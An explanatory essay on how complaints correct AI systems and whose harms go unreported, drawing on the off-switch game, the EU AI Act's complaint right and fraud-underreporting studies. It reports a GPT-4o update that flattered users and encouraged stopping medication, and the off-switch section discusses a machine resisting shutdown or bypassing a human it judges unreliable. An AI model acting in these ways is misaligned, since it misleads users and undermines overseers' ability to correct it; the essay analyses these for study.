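# Who gets heard when AI systems are corrected by complaints

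## How does a complaint change what an AI system aims for?

Complaint-driven correction is the practice of changing an AI system after people object to what it does. Every AI system has an objective, which is what its developers train or instruct it to achieve. The objective may be a numerical reward (a chatbot scores higher for answers that people like), a rule (reject loan applicants below a certain credit score) or a specification (a written description of how the system should behave). Developers rarely get the objective right the first time, because they cannot foresee every use of the system or everyone it will affect. So they rely partly on how people react after release, such as when a user presses thumbs-down, a benefit claimant appeals, a parent sues or a courier ignores the route on her screen.

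A reaction of this kind becomes a correction signal when developers, regulators or the system itself treat it as evidence that the objective is wrong, but often nobody does. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes food delivery workers in China who skipped the platform's suggested routes and took shortcuts they knew to be faster. This is non-compliance, which means working around a system's instructions without necessarily complaining about them. If a platform logged only delivery times, its records would show that the meal arrived on time but not that the suggested route was bad.

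The people who send signals are also only some of those the system affects. An affected person is anyone whose life the system's behaviour changes, whether or not they use it. Harmed people differ widely in how likely they are to complain.

### Redress and correction

A complaint can succeed through redress, which reverses or repairs a decision about one person, or through correction, which changes the system's objective for everyone. For example, a bank's lending model might reject self-employed applicants because their income varies from month to month. If one of them appeals and a clerk reads her tax returns and approves the loan, she gets redress, but the model keeps rejecting applicants like her. Correction would require the bank to change how the model treats irregular income. That would help applicants who never appealed, though it might come too late to help her.

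The effect of a complaint depends on what the recipient does with it, as two American reporting schemes show. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. A customer may well get her money back, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that grew out of patterns in the database, even though academic researchers have found troubling ones. VAERS staff look for side effects that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors treating single cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination had noticed the condition but had not seen a pattern. Researchers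 who analysed VAERS reports helped to establish that the raised risk fell mainly on younger men.

People who fix a problem for themselves tend to leave the system's objective unchanged. DeVrio and her co-authors collected 96 documented cases of people responding to algorithmic harm, and found that self-protection often works faster than pressure on the operator but works within the system's existing logic. Users of Booking.com who distrusted its hotel scores tried to shift them by altering their own ratings, but the algorithm could not produce a score below 2.5, however bad the hotel. By contrast, students who protested against algorithmically generated A-level grades, the British school-leaving results, got the authorities to revoke those grades and use teachers' assessments instead.

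### Four routes from complaint to objective

The most automatic way for complaints to change what a chatbot aims for is through ratings. A developer collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, or asks people which of two answers they prefer, and typically trains a second model to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Nobody has to read individual complaints, and people who never rate anything are represented only to the extent that the raters resemble them.

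Developers can also read the feedback and change the system by hand. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A rollback only restores an earlier version. To keep the fault from coming back, a developer also has to revise the specification, the training or the tests that a new version must pass. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and retweets did much to prompt OpenAI's response, because they showed that many users had the same problem. Reddit threads about users' severe "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT brought no comparable public response, although Dai and colleagues accept that this problem was probably harder to fix.

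Regulators and courts can also force a change that the developer would not have made on its own. They usually forbid a result or order the developer to comply with a law, and the developer's engineers turn that into a new rule, reward or specification.

The remaining route doesn't need a developer as an intermediary, because the system itself treats human resistance as evidence about its goal. So far this route is mostly theoretical, and the best-known model of it is the off-switch game.

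### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine would have reason to let a human stop it. It starts from the familiar worry that a machine sure of its goal may resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it does not know how good or bad the plan would be.

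Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because a human who knows her own interests will let the good plan run and stop the bad one. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were already certain of the plan's value, it would learn nothing from her decision, and waiting would have no advantage.

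All this assumes that she judges well. If she presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot should go ahead without asking. For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ²R − |μ|C

R measures how strongly her willingness to let the plan run rises with its true value to her, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement raise Δ, while a strong prior opinion about the plan, for or against, lowers it. But designers cannot just make the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot with too much doubt keeps deferring and is too inefficient to be useful.

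Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the child's judgement is poor. This seems right, but by the same reasoning a system learns less from the resistance of anyone whose judgement it rates as poor, and it may rate people wrongly.

A larger difficulty for complaints is that the model contains only one human, who both bears the effects of the plan and holds the switch. When she presses it, she reveals something about the welfare the robot is trying to serve. This can fail when the plan also affects someone else. If it raises the switch-holder's welfare by 10 and lowers her neighbour's by 30, a self-interested switch-holder lets it run, and the robot takes her decision as confirmation that the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players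 could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems together, but that reading treats humanity as one switch-holder with a single set of interests. They leave the addition of a second human to future work. The game thus gives a machine a reason to accept correction but doesn't specify whose correction it should accept.

### Exit, voice and fire alarms

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A firm can learn from exit that something is wrong, but not what. Voice gives the firm more information but takes more effort from the speaker. Hirschman also noted that exit can reduce voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the firm then stops hearing their complaints.

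Someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in a few minutes (exit), but a claimant whose benefits agency scores her with an algorithm has no rival agency and can only speak up (voice). Sometimes people can turn exit into voice. In one case that DeVrio and colleagues collected, Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together to fake a shortage of drivers, which raised their fares. This tactic takes coordination, so it isn't available to a driver who logs off alone.

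Whoever receives complaints can either wait for them or look for problems independently. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named these two strategies in a study of how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can object, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody minds and still miss most of the bad ones, whereas alarms direct them to decisions that have drawn objections. The people who complain also do much of the work of finding problems, and the legislator who helps them gets the credit.

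The argument carries over to AI fairly well. No developer can inspect every chatbot conversation, and users run into faults that no tester thought of.

But fire alarms only help people who are able to raise them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe alarms as pulled by "groups dissatisfied with agency decisions", and a group needs members, money and some idea of which decision hurt it. Publicity also matters. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) contrasts the headlines that fire alarms attract with the mundane work of patrols, which Congress has tended to avoid. Congress does not avoid that work entirely, since MacDonald and McGrath also find that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. An organised industry is still much more likely to be heard than scattered individuals who each lost a little.

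AI developers also look for problems without waiting for complaints, through tests before release and audits afterwards. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations with Claude models into clusters to look for patterns of use that nobody anticipated. It can include users who never complained, but not people who never used Claude.

### Users, and everyone else

Most feedback tools miss people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it themselves. The thumbs-down button appears under the answer, where the user sees it. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool has no such button, and neither does a patient whose doctor dictates to an AI note-taker or a man whose wife has come to believe a chatbot's delusional claims. They may not even know that an AI system was involved.

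Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to collect what people affected by an AI system know about it. An administrator invites these people to report on one particular system, combines the reports over time to build a picture of how it behaves, and acts when that picture meets some condition. The reports have to concern the same system because scattered news stories about many systems cannot show that any one of them fails a particular group. Combining reports distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary complaints desk, where staff can close every case without noticing that the cases are alike. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind for AI systems is in mainstream use.

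The effect of a complaint depends largely on who runs the complaint process. A developer can investigate reports quickly and repair the system, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body has more freedom to put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it has little information beyond the reports and often runs out of money.

The administrator also decides who counts as affected. Dai and colleagues allow that users' families and patients could count, but their worked examples are narrower. For ChatGPT, they list only its users. For an AI medical scribe, they list the healthcare workers who use it, although a garbled medication schedule would harm the patient. They also concede that people will not report if they have never heard of the scheme or find it burdensome, and that different groups may report at different rates. Aggregation can reveal a pattern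 among the reports that arrive, but a group that sends none will appear to have no problem unless the administrator has another source of information.

### The right to complain under EU law

In the European Union, people can now complain formally about an AI system they do not use. Article 85 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants do not appear to need any special legal interest or proof of damage, so a neighbour, a parent or a charity could object to a system without having used it.

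Article 85 does more to correct AI systems than to provide redress. The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance, under procedures it sets itself. But the Article does not entitle a complainant to have the decision that hurt her reversed, so she has to seek that under other law. The official reason, given on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system harms.

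The Article 85 right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), it left unchanged the starting dates it did not specifically address, and Article 85's is one of those. A job applicant can already complain about a hiring system, but she cannot yet allege a breach of the main high-risk duties, because those will not bind such systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A complaint must allege an infringement, not just harm, so until those dates it has to rest on rules already in force, such as the Act's outright prohibitions or its transparency duties.

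National authorities handle most systems. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the Office may use its powers on its own initiative or after an Article 85 complaint. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the system. Because the Act uses the word "may", a complaint does not oblige the Office to open an investigation.

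The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a detailed description of the alleged infringement and the complainant's identity and contact details. The Office promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints. A separate whistleblower channel does, but only from people with a professional connection to the companies concerned, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). A member of the public harmed by a system therefore has to give her name to complain.

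## Which people who are harmed go on to complain?

A harmed person must take three steps before anyone receives her complaint. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls them naming, blaming and claiming.

Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Felstiner and his co-authors give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers came to see their condition as a problem. Blaming means holding somebody else at fault, such as the employer or the manufacturer of the insulation. It also requires the workers to believe that a remedy is possible, however unlikely. Claiming means telling the party they blame and asking for that remedy.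 If that party refuses, offers less or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most people drop out early. They never see the experience as an injury, or they blame nobody, or they tell their friends but not the party responsible. Felstiner and colleagues also suspected that social inequality has much of its effect at these early steps, where it is hard to see. If so, reforms that make the later steps easier, such as small claims courts and free legal advice, mainly help people who have already named a harm and blamed someone for it, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. A more prominent appeal button on an automated decision could have the same effect, because applicants must already suspect that something went wrong before they press it.

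### How many grievances become claims?

In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, Miller and Sarat (1980) measured part of this loss through a telephone survey of 5,147 American households. Interviewers asked about 33 types of problem from the previous three years and mostly limited their questions to problems worth $1,000 or more. Just over 40 per cent of households reported at least one grievance, meaning a problem for which they already blamed someone. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 grievances, for all types together and for three types that stood out.

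| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Accidents and damage | Discrimination | Disputes after divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Went to court | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Out of every 1,000 grievances, 282 never led to a claim. Of the 718 claims, 449 became disputes. The other 269 met no resistance, so this second drop is less worrying than it looks. About two-thirds of claimants eventually got some or all of what they asked for.

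Discrimination was the main exception. Fewer than three in ten people who believed that an employer, landlord or school had discriminated against them asked for a remedy, and most of those who asked got nothing. The five districts surveyed had many agencies that handled such claims and were cheap to use, so a lack of places to complain does not explain the low figure, although other research had found those agencies slow and ineffective. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone refused a job usually needs another job more urgently than a remedy, and may no longer want to work for that employer. She may also fear being known as a troublemaker, or be unsure whether the law covers what happened to her.

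A further 26.6 per cent of people with a discrimination grievance had complained without asking for anything. These complaints could help correct a system as much as claims could, because they contain the same information about what went wrong. A lawyer might overlook them, since there is nothing to win.

Miller and Sarat also tried to predict which households would claim. Using income, education, age, sex and ethnicity reduced their prediction errors by only about 2 per cent. Adding a household's legal contacts and past disputes, the type of problem and whether the opponent was an organisation raised the reduction to 24 per cent. With the other factors held constant, households earning more than $30,000 a year were still about 20 percentage points more likely to claim than those earning less than $10,000.

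No group was consistently less likely to complain. Black households were about 24 percentage points less likely than white households to make a claim over a consumer problem, but about 17 points more likely to make one over discrimination. A developer therefore can't assume that the groups that under-report one kind of harm also under-report others.

These figures probably overstate the share of harmed people who complain. The survey began with grievances, so it doesn't estimate how many people fail to name a harm or to blame anyone for it. Felstiner and colleagues expected the most people to drop out at those steps. A shipyard worker with undiagnosed asbestosis would have told the interviewer that he had no problem. The survey also left out households without telephones and most small problems, which people have less reason to pursue.

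### What AI changes at each step

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar sequence for harms from AI. They picture it as a funnel with six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database of AI incidents:

- **Detection:** the harm happens and somebody could notice it.
- **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
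- **Recording:** somebody writes the harm down or stores evidence of it, and the evidence is not lost.
- **Disclosure and reporting:** a person who sees that evidence tells others about it, for instance in a news article.
- **Capture:** the database's editors or software find that account.
- **Scope:** the account counts as an incident under the database's rules.

Detection corresponds closely to naming, and attribution to blaming. Recording and disclosure replace claiming, although the person who reports the harm may be a journalist or researcher rather than the victim. Capture and scope have no counterpart in the older scheme. They depend on the people who run the database, so a victim's case can be left out even if the victim does everything right.

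AI can make naming harder because many of its harms are visible only by comparison. When a screening tool rejects a job applicant, she does not see the applicants with the same qualifications whom it let through. Rejection is also an ordinary part of looking for work, so she may not recognize it as a harm, just as the shipyard worker expected to be short of breath.

Blaming someone else also gets harder. An applicant who knows that software screened her may still not know whether to blame the employer, the firm that sold the tool or the developer of the model inside it. A chatbot user who acts on bad tax advice may decide that he asked the question badly. In Felstiner's terms, he has named a harm but has no grievance, because he holds nobody else responsible.

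Complaining has become easier, but mostly for people who already use AI systems. They can click a thumbs-down in a second or ask a chatbot to help draft a letter of complaint. A rejected applicant still has to find out where to send one. AI may therefore widen the gap in complaints between people who use it and everyone else.

Mengesha and colleagues describe which harms tend to get through all six filters. If an American chatbot produces something shocking that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement, the incident will very probably reach a database. Suppose that a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each resident loses a little, none can afford to bring a case, and no reporter covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model before anyone describes the pattern, so a database built from news reports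 would not include the harm.

Small disadvantages at each filter multiply into a large one. In an invented example, a harm to one group has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of the six filters, and a harm to another group has a 50 per cent chance. About 12 per cent of the first group's harms reach the database (0.7 to the sixth power), against fewer than 2 per cent of the second group's. If the two groups' harms were equally common, the second group's would look more than seven times rarer. Mengesha and his co-authors do not estimate the real losses at each filter, so the true size of this effect is unknown.

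### Why fewer complaints may mean less harm

It is tempting to look for reticent groups by counting complaints, but a low count has two possible causes. The harm rate is the share of a group that a system harms. The complaint propensity is the probability that a person who has been harmed complains. If each harmed person complains at most once, then

complaints per head = harm rate × complaint propensity

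If a system harms 1 per cent of one group and a fifth of those harmed complain, the developer receives 2 complaints per 1,000 members. If it harms 4 per cent of another group and a twentieth of those harmed complain, the developer also receives 2 per 1,000, although the second group is harmed at four times the rate. The error that results when people who respond differ from people who do not is called selection bias, and the developer cannot measure it from the complaints alone.

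Counts over time have the same weakness, and they are even harder to interpret because more people use AI every year. Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate three things that a raw count combines: how many people a system reaches, how often it harms them, and how readily people report the harm.

Mengesha and his co-authors illustrate this with conversations in which American users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, contained two matching individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. They estimate that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, the share of conversations that went badly fell from roughly 60 per cent to a third, although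 the rise in reported cases makes the danger look as if it is growing.

The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI measured its models' failures on conversations it described as challenging, so the estimated number of bad responses may well be too high. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the reported cases would still be a tiny fraction of them. Most bad responses do not end in a death or a lawsuit, and news reports rarely cover those that don't.

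To find out which harmed people do not complain, a researcher needs a list of harmed people that does not depend on complaints. Felstiner and colleagues recognized this in 1980 and noted that researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts. Decades later, an American regulator turned out to have such lists.

### Nine frauds with lists of victims

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sues a company for fraud, it often obtains the company's customer database. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used such databases from nine cases to find where the victims lived. He then compared the victims, by postcode, with the people who had complained about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, which gathers complaints made to government agencies and to private bodies such as the Better Business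 Bureaus.

The cases differed widely. Ideal Financial bought people's applications for short-term loans and used the bank details in them to take $30 or $40 each from about two million people. WinFixer told computer users that a scan had found malicious software and sold them a program to remove it. MoneyNow sold about 1,800 people a home business that did not exist, and they lost about $2,800 each on average.

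The figures for Ideal show why the list of victims matters. Relative to population, postcodes with a black majority had 162 per cent more victims than the national average but produced only 82 per cent more complaints about the company. That is about 30 per cent fewer complaints per victim than in the country as a whole. Someone with only the complaints might have concluded that people there were unusually vocal.

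Complaint data in general can mislead in the same way. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, Raval (2019) examined millions of complaints without victim lists and found higher complaint rates in more heavily black communities and lower rates in more heavily Hispanic ones. His nine cases suggest that victims in both kinds of community are less likely to complain.

To separate race from income, education and other differences between places, Raval fitted a statistical model to 28,604 postcodes. Each characteristic of a postcode has one coefficient for its effect on the complaint rate (β_C) and another for its effect on the victim rate (β_V). When the characteristic rises by an amount Δ, the ratio of complaints to victims changes by a factor of

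exp((β_C − β_V)Δ)

If a characteristic raises complaints and victims in the same proportion, the two coefficients cancel and the factor is 1. The ratio of complaints to victims falls by 61 per cent as the share of black residents goes from 0 to 100 per cent, and by 43 per cent for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. Few places are at either extreme. By the same formula, the ratio falls by about 38 per cent as the share of black residents goes from 0 to 50 per cent.

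The result does not depend on one unusual fraud. When Raval analysed the nine cases separately, the ratio fell as the black share rose in all nine, and as the Hispanic share rose in seven. But many of these estimates were imprecise, and he could rule out chance in only six cases for the black share and five for the Hispanic share.

The direction of this finding is more certain than the exact percentages, which come from a working paper dated October 2018. Later that month, Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) cited the same study as finding that heavily black areas were 44 per cent less likely to complain, relative to their rate of victimisation, and heavily Hispanic areas 36 per cent. These lower figures may describe places that are heavily but not entirely black or Hispanic, which would bring them close to what the formula predicts, or they may come from another draft. The abstract of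 the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2020, also called *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, keeps the main conclusion, "much lower complaint rates in heavily minority areas", but gives no percentage.

Raval's data are also grouped by postcode, and he did not know the race of any individual victim or complainant. Black victims may complain less than white victims wherever they live, or everyone in a heavily black postcode, including white residents, may complain less because of something about the place. The data can't distinguish these explanations. A developer who used Raval's figures to give extra weight to complaints from individual black users would be assuming the first explanation.

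The study probably also misses some victims who stay silent because of how Raval selected his cases. He needed at least 150 complaints about a company to analyse it, and he could use only frauds that the authorities had pursued. Regulators choose their targets partly from complaints, so a fraud whose victims hardly ever complained was unlikely to be included.

### Do victims lack information or trust?

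How to get more victims to complain depends on why they don't. Advertising might help if they do not know that they have lost money or where to report it, but it probably won't if they know both and think complaining is pointless.

Raval tested the first possibility by comparing frauds that cost each victim $30 to $110 with frauds that cost thousands. People can overlook a small charge on a bank statement, but someone who paid $2,800 for a business that never appeared knows about the loss and has good reason to find out where to complain. If missing information were the cause, the difference between areas should shrink when losses are large, but it didn't shrink reliably. The table shows this comparison and another that separates complaints to government bodies from complaints to the Better Business Bureaus.

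| Complaints included | Fall in complaints per victim, black share from 0 to 100% | Fall in complaints per victim, Hispanic share from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | 61% | 43% |
| Five low-loss cases | 52% | 76% |
| Three high-loss cases | 80% | 47% |
| To government, seven cases | 82% | 58% |
| To Better Business Bureaus, seven cases | 51% | 71% |
| To government, Ideal only | 70% | 58% |
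| To Better Business Bureaus, Ideal only | 63% | 74% |

When losses were larger, the fall was steeper for the black share and gentler for the Hispanic share, but still substantial for both. This counts against the idea that victims simply did not notice, but it isn't a clean test because the high-loss frauds all sold business opportunities or coaching, and people who buy those may differ from people who apply for short-term loans. Someone can also lose thousands of dollars without knowing that the FTC takes complaints.

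Raval then considered distrust as an explanation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 39 per cent of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16 per cent of black respondents and 17 per cent of Hispanic respondents. But distrust of government seemed a poor explanation, because black and Hispanic respondents expressed slightly more trust in government administrators than white respondents did. If black and Hispanic victims were avoiding the government, they should also have made up a larger share of complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. Across seven cases, this was true of black victims but not of Hispanic victims. Because the mix of complaints varied so much between companies, Raval repeated the comparison for Ideal alone and found no statistically significant difference between complaints to the government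 and complaints to the bureaus.

Poverty did not explain the pattern either. The fall associated with the black share was 61 per cent in areas with a median household income of $30,000 and 66 per cent in areas with $100,000. For Hispanic victims, Raval also considered language and fear of immigration enforcement. Both should matter most where many residents were born abroad, but the estimates showed a fall where few were and a rise where many were. These estimates are imprecise, and fear may still matter to an individual who has something to lose by giving her name.

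Raval's remaining explanation is a broader alienation. People who feel shut out of mainstream institutions may doubt that anyone will act on a complaint, or may regard being cheated as normal. He calls the evidence for this limited, and it is mostly indirect, because he reached the explanation by eliminating others and had no measure of how much the victims themselves trusted anyone. If he is right, developers may achieve little by telling people where the complaint form is unless those people also have some reason to believe that complaining changes things.

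### How much more should a complaint from a quiet area count?

Raval used the same model to calculate how far each postcode's complaints understate its victims. His weight for postcode *i* is

wᵢ = exp(Σₛ (β_V,ₛ − β_C,ₛ) Dᵢₛ)

where Dᵢₛ is the postcode's value for characteristic *s*, such as its black share or the logarithm of its median income. This is the earlier factor turned upside down, so a place whose victims rarely complain gets a high weight. Raval scaled the weights so that the median postcode has a weight of 1.

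Most postcodes need little adjustment, and half have weights between 0.86 and 1.19. The median weight for majority-black postcodes is 1.97, so a complaint from one of them should count about twice as much as one from the median postcode. In Los Angeles, the weights are below 1 in Malibu and Santa Monica and above 2 in South Central and East Los Angeles.

In 2015, postcodes that were almost entirely black sent Consumer Sentinel 30 to 40 per cent more fraud complaints per head than postcodes with no black residents. After Raval applied the weights, their implied rate of victimisation was about 3.5 times as high. The gap grew because complaints per victim were 61 per cent lower in the almost entirely black postcodes, so each complaint there stands for about 2.6 times as many victims (1.35 × 2.6 ≈ 3.5). For Hispanic areas, the weights reversed the ranking. Almost entirely Hispanic postcodes had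 about half the complaint rate of those with no Hispanic residents, but an implied rate of victimisation about 10 per cent higher.

Surveys that ask people directly about fraud also find that it affects minorities more, which gives the weights some support. But Raval estimated the weights from nine frauds and applied them to every kind of fraud complaint. In Miller and Sarat's survey, black households were slower to claim over consumer problems and quicker to claim over discrimination, so such weights may not hold for a different kind of harm.

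### Do people who complain simply have more at stake?

One possible defense of complaint-driven correction is that people complain when a harm matters to them, so those who stay silent have little at stake. On this view, correcting systems in response to complaints fixes the worst harms before the trivial ones, as it should.

People seem more likely to complain when they have lost more. Raval's five low-loss frauds drew between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims, while the three high-loss frauds drew between about 28 and 144. Miller and Sarat, whose survey concentrated on costly problems, found that most people with a grievance made a claim. If a developer receives many complaints about one fault and few about another from the same sort of people, it has some reason to think the first fault is worse.

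But the argument also has to explain differences between groups, not only between harms, and it explains those poorly. Raval compared victims of the same companies and found fewer complaints per victim in heavily black areas, both where people had lost $40 and where they had lost thousands. The argument would hold only if victims in those areas lost less, or cared less, than other victims of the same fraud.

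People who complain probably had more to lose than those who don't. A $100 charge is an irritation to a rich household and may be a week's food for a poor one, so if stakes alone decided who complained, poorer places should complain more about the same fraud. In Raval's model, however, doubling median household income raises complaints per victim by 31 per cent. Miller and Sarat also found that the richest households were the most likely to claim. Stakes can therefore help a developer rank harms within a group, but comparing groups by the number of complaints will tend to favour the better off.

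Even for the high-loss fraud with the highest complaint rate, 144 per 1,000 victims, more than 85 per cent of victims do not appear in the records. Some of them may have complained to the company or their bank instead, but Consumer Sentinel would not show those complaints.

### Complainers can want different things

The harms discussed so far are ones that everybody dislikes, and the problem is that some groups make too few complaints about them. A fraud victim who stays silent presumably wants the same thing as one who complains. But people disagree on many questions about AI. For example, some users object when a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses, while others would object if it answered. If the people who complain mostly favor one side, correction can move the system away from what most affected people want.

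A local planning meeting shows how this could happen. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults is considering a new block of flats, which 6,000 favour and 4,000 oppose. The opponents expect noise and a worse view, while most supporters expect only slightly lower rents. If one opponent in 100 comes to speak but only one supporter in 500, the planning board hears 40 people against the flats and 12 in favour.

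Most residents favoured the flats, but a board that treated its speakers as a sample of the town would conclude that more than three-quarters opposed them. Some of the imbalance may be fair, since people who live next door to the site have more at stake than people across town. But the board cannot tell from the speeches how much of the imbalance is due to these stakes and how much to who knew about the meeting or had a free evening.

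Such a meeting can also miss many of the people who would gain most from new homes, because they do not live in the town yet and may not know about the meeting. A survey of residents would not reach them either.

Residents who speak to planning boards are discussing buildings that do not exist yet, while complainants usually describe something that has already happened to them, but the same problem can affect both. A board could give every quiet neighbourhood double weight and still be misled if the few people who spoke for each one were those who disliked new housing. Raval's weights correct for how many people complain in different places, but this correction relies on the assumption that within each place the complainants resemble the victims who stayed silent.

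The large chatbot developers do not appear to publish the age, income, ethnicity or first language of the people who press thumbs-up and thumbs-down, or how these people compare with users who never rate anything. Outside researchers struggle to answer even simpler questions. When Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots mishandle talk of suicide, they had to treat users of all ages alike, although most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers. OpenAI had published the weekly share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning, but by May 2026 Google had released no such figure for Gemini.

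Developers could find out more about who complains than they publish. Raval points out that a retailer such as Amazon has the delivery addresses of everyone who buys a product and of everyone who complains, so it could compare the two groups much as he did. A chatbot developer could likewise compare accounts that send ratings with accounts that do not. But in Raval's cases, the company had cheated everyone on its customer list. A list of chatbot users includes some people the chatbot harmed and far more whom it served well, and a user who never presses thumbs-down could belong to either group.

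## What does silence tell an AI system about harm?

A user who never complains may have nothing to complain about, or she may have been harmed and said nothing. Complaints per head depend on both the harm rate and the complaint propensity, so for a whole group,

expected complaints = group size × harm rate × complaint propensity

A developer can count complaints and usually knows how many users it has, but it may have little idea how many other people its system affects.

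### Two groups of 10,000

Suppose an AI system affects two groups of 10,000 people each. It harms 5 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. Of the people harmed, 20 per cent complain in A and 4 per cent complain in B, and nobody else complains. Group A then sends 100 complaints (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20) and group B sends 40 (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.04). A developer who set priorities by the number of complaints would attend to A first, although B has twice as many harmed people.

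Very different situations would produce the same 40 complaints from B. The table gives four of them.

| Harm rate in B | Complaint propensity in B | Harmed people | Share of silent people who are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | 40 | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 200 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 1,000 | 9.6% |
| 40% | 1% | 4,000 | 39.8% |

A developer who assumed that people in B complain as readily as people in A would estimate that 200 people had been harmed, a fifth of the true number.

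Collecting complaints for longer doesn't show how much harm goes unreported. Statisticians often treat the true number of events as a random count with average λ, and suppose that people report each event with probability p. The number of reported events then averages λp, so years of reports can give a precise estimate of λp and still leave λ and p unknown. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) starts from this model and separates λ from p by adding outside information about how common assaults are and how often students report them.

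The number of complaints also depends on how long a problem lasts. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that researchers cannot infer how readily residents report incidents from the number reported unless they also know how often incidents happen and how long they last. If a developer repairs one fault within a day and leaves another for a month, the second will probably draw more complaints even if people are equally willing to report both.

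Breaking the data down by age or sex may not help the developer either. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tries to estimate the rate of all injuries from violence using only hospital admissions. Sex affected both the injury rate and the share of injured people admitted, and the model could not separate these effects without extra constraints. Income or first language could cause the same problem for an AI system if it affects both whom the system harms and who complains.

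### The chance that a silent person was harmed

If the developer did know both factors, it could work out what silence means with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence. Write h for the harm rate and p for the complaint propensity. As long as nobody complains without harm,

P(harmed | silent) = h(1 − p) / (1 − hp)

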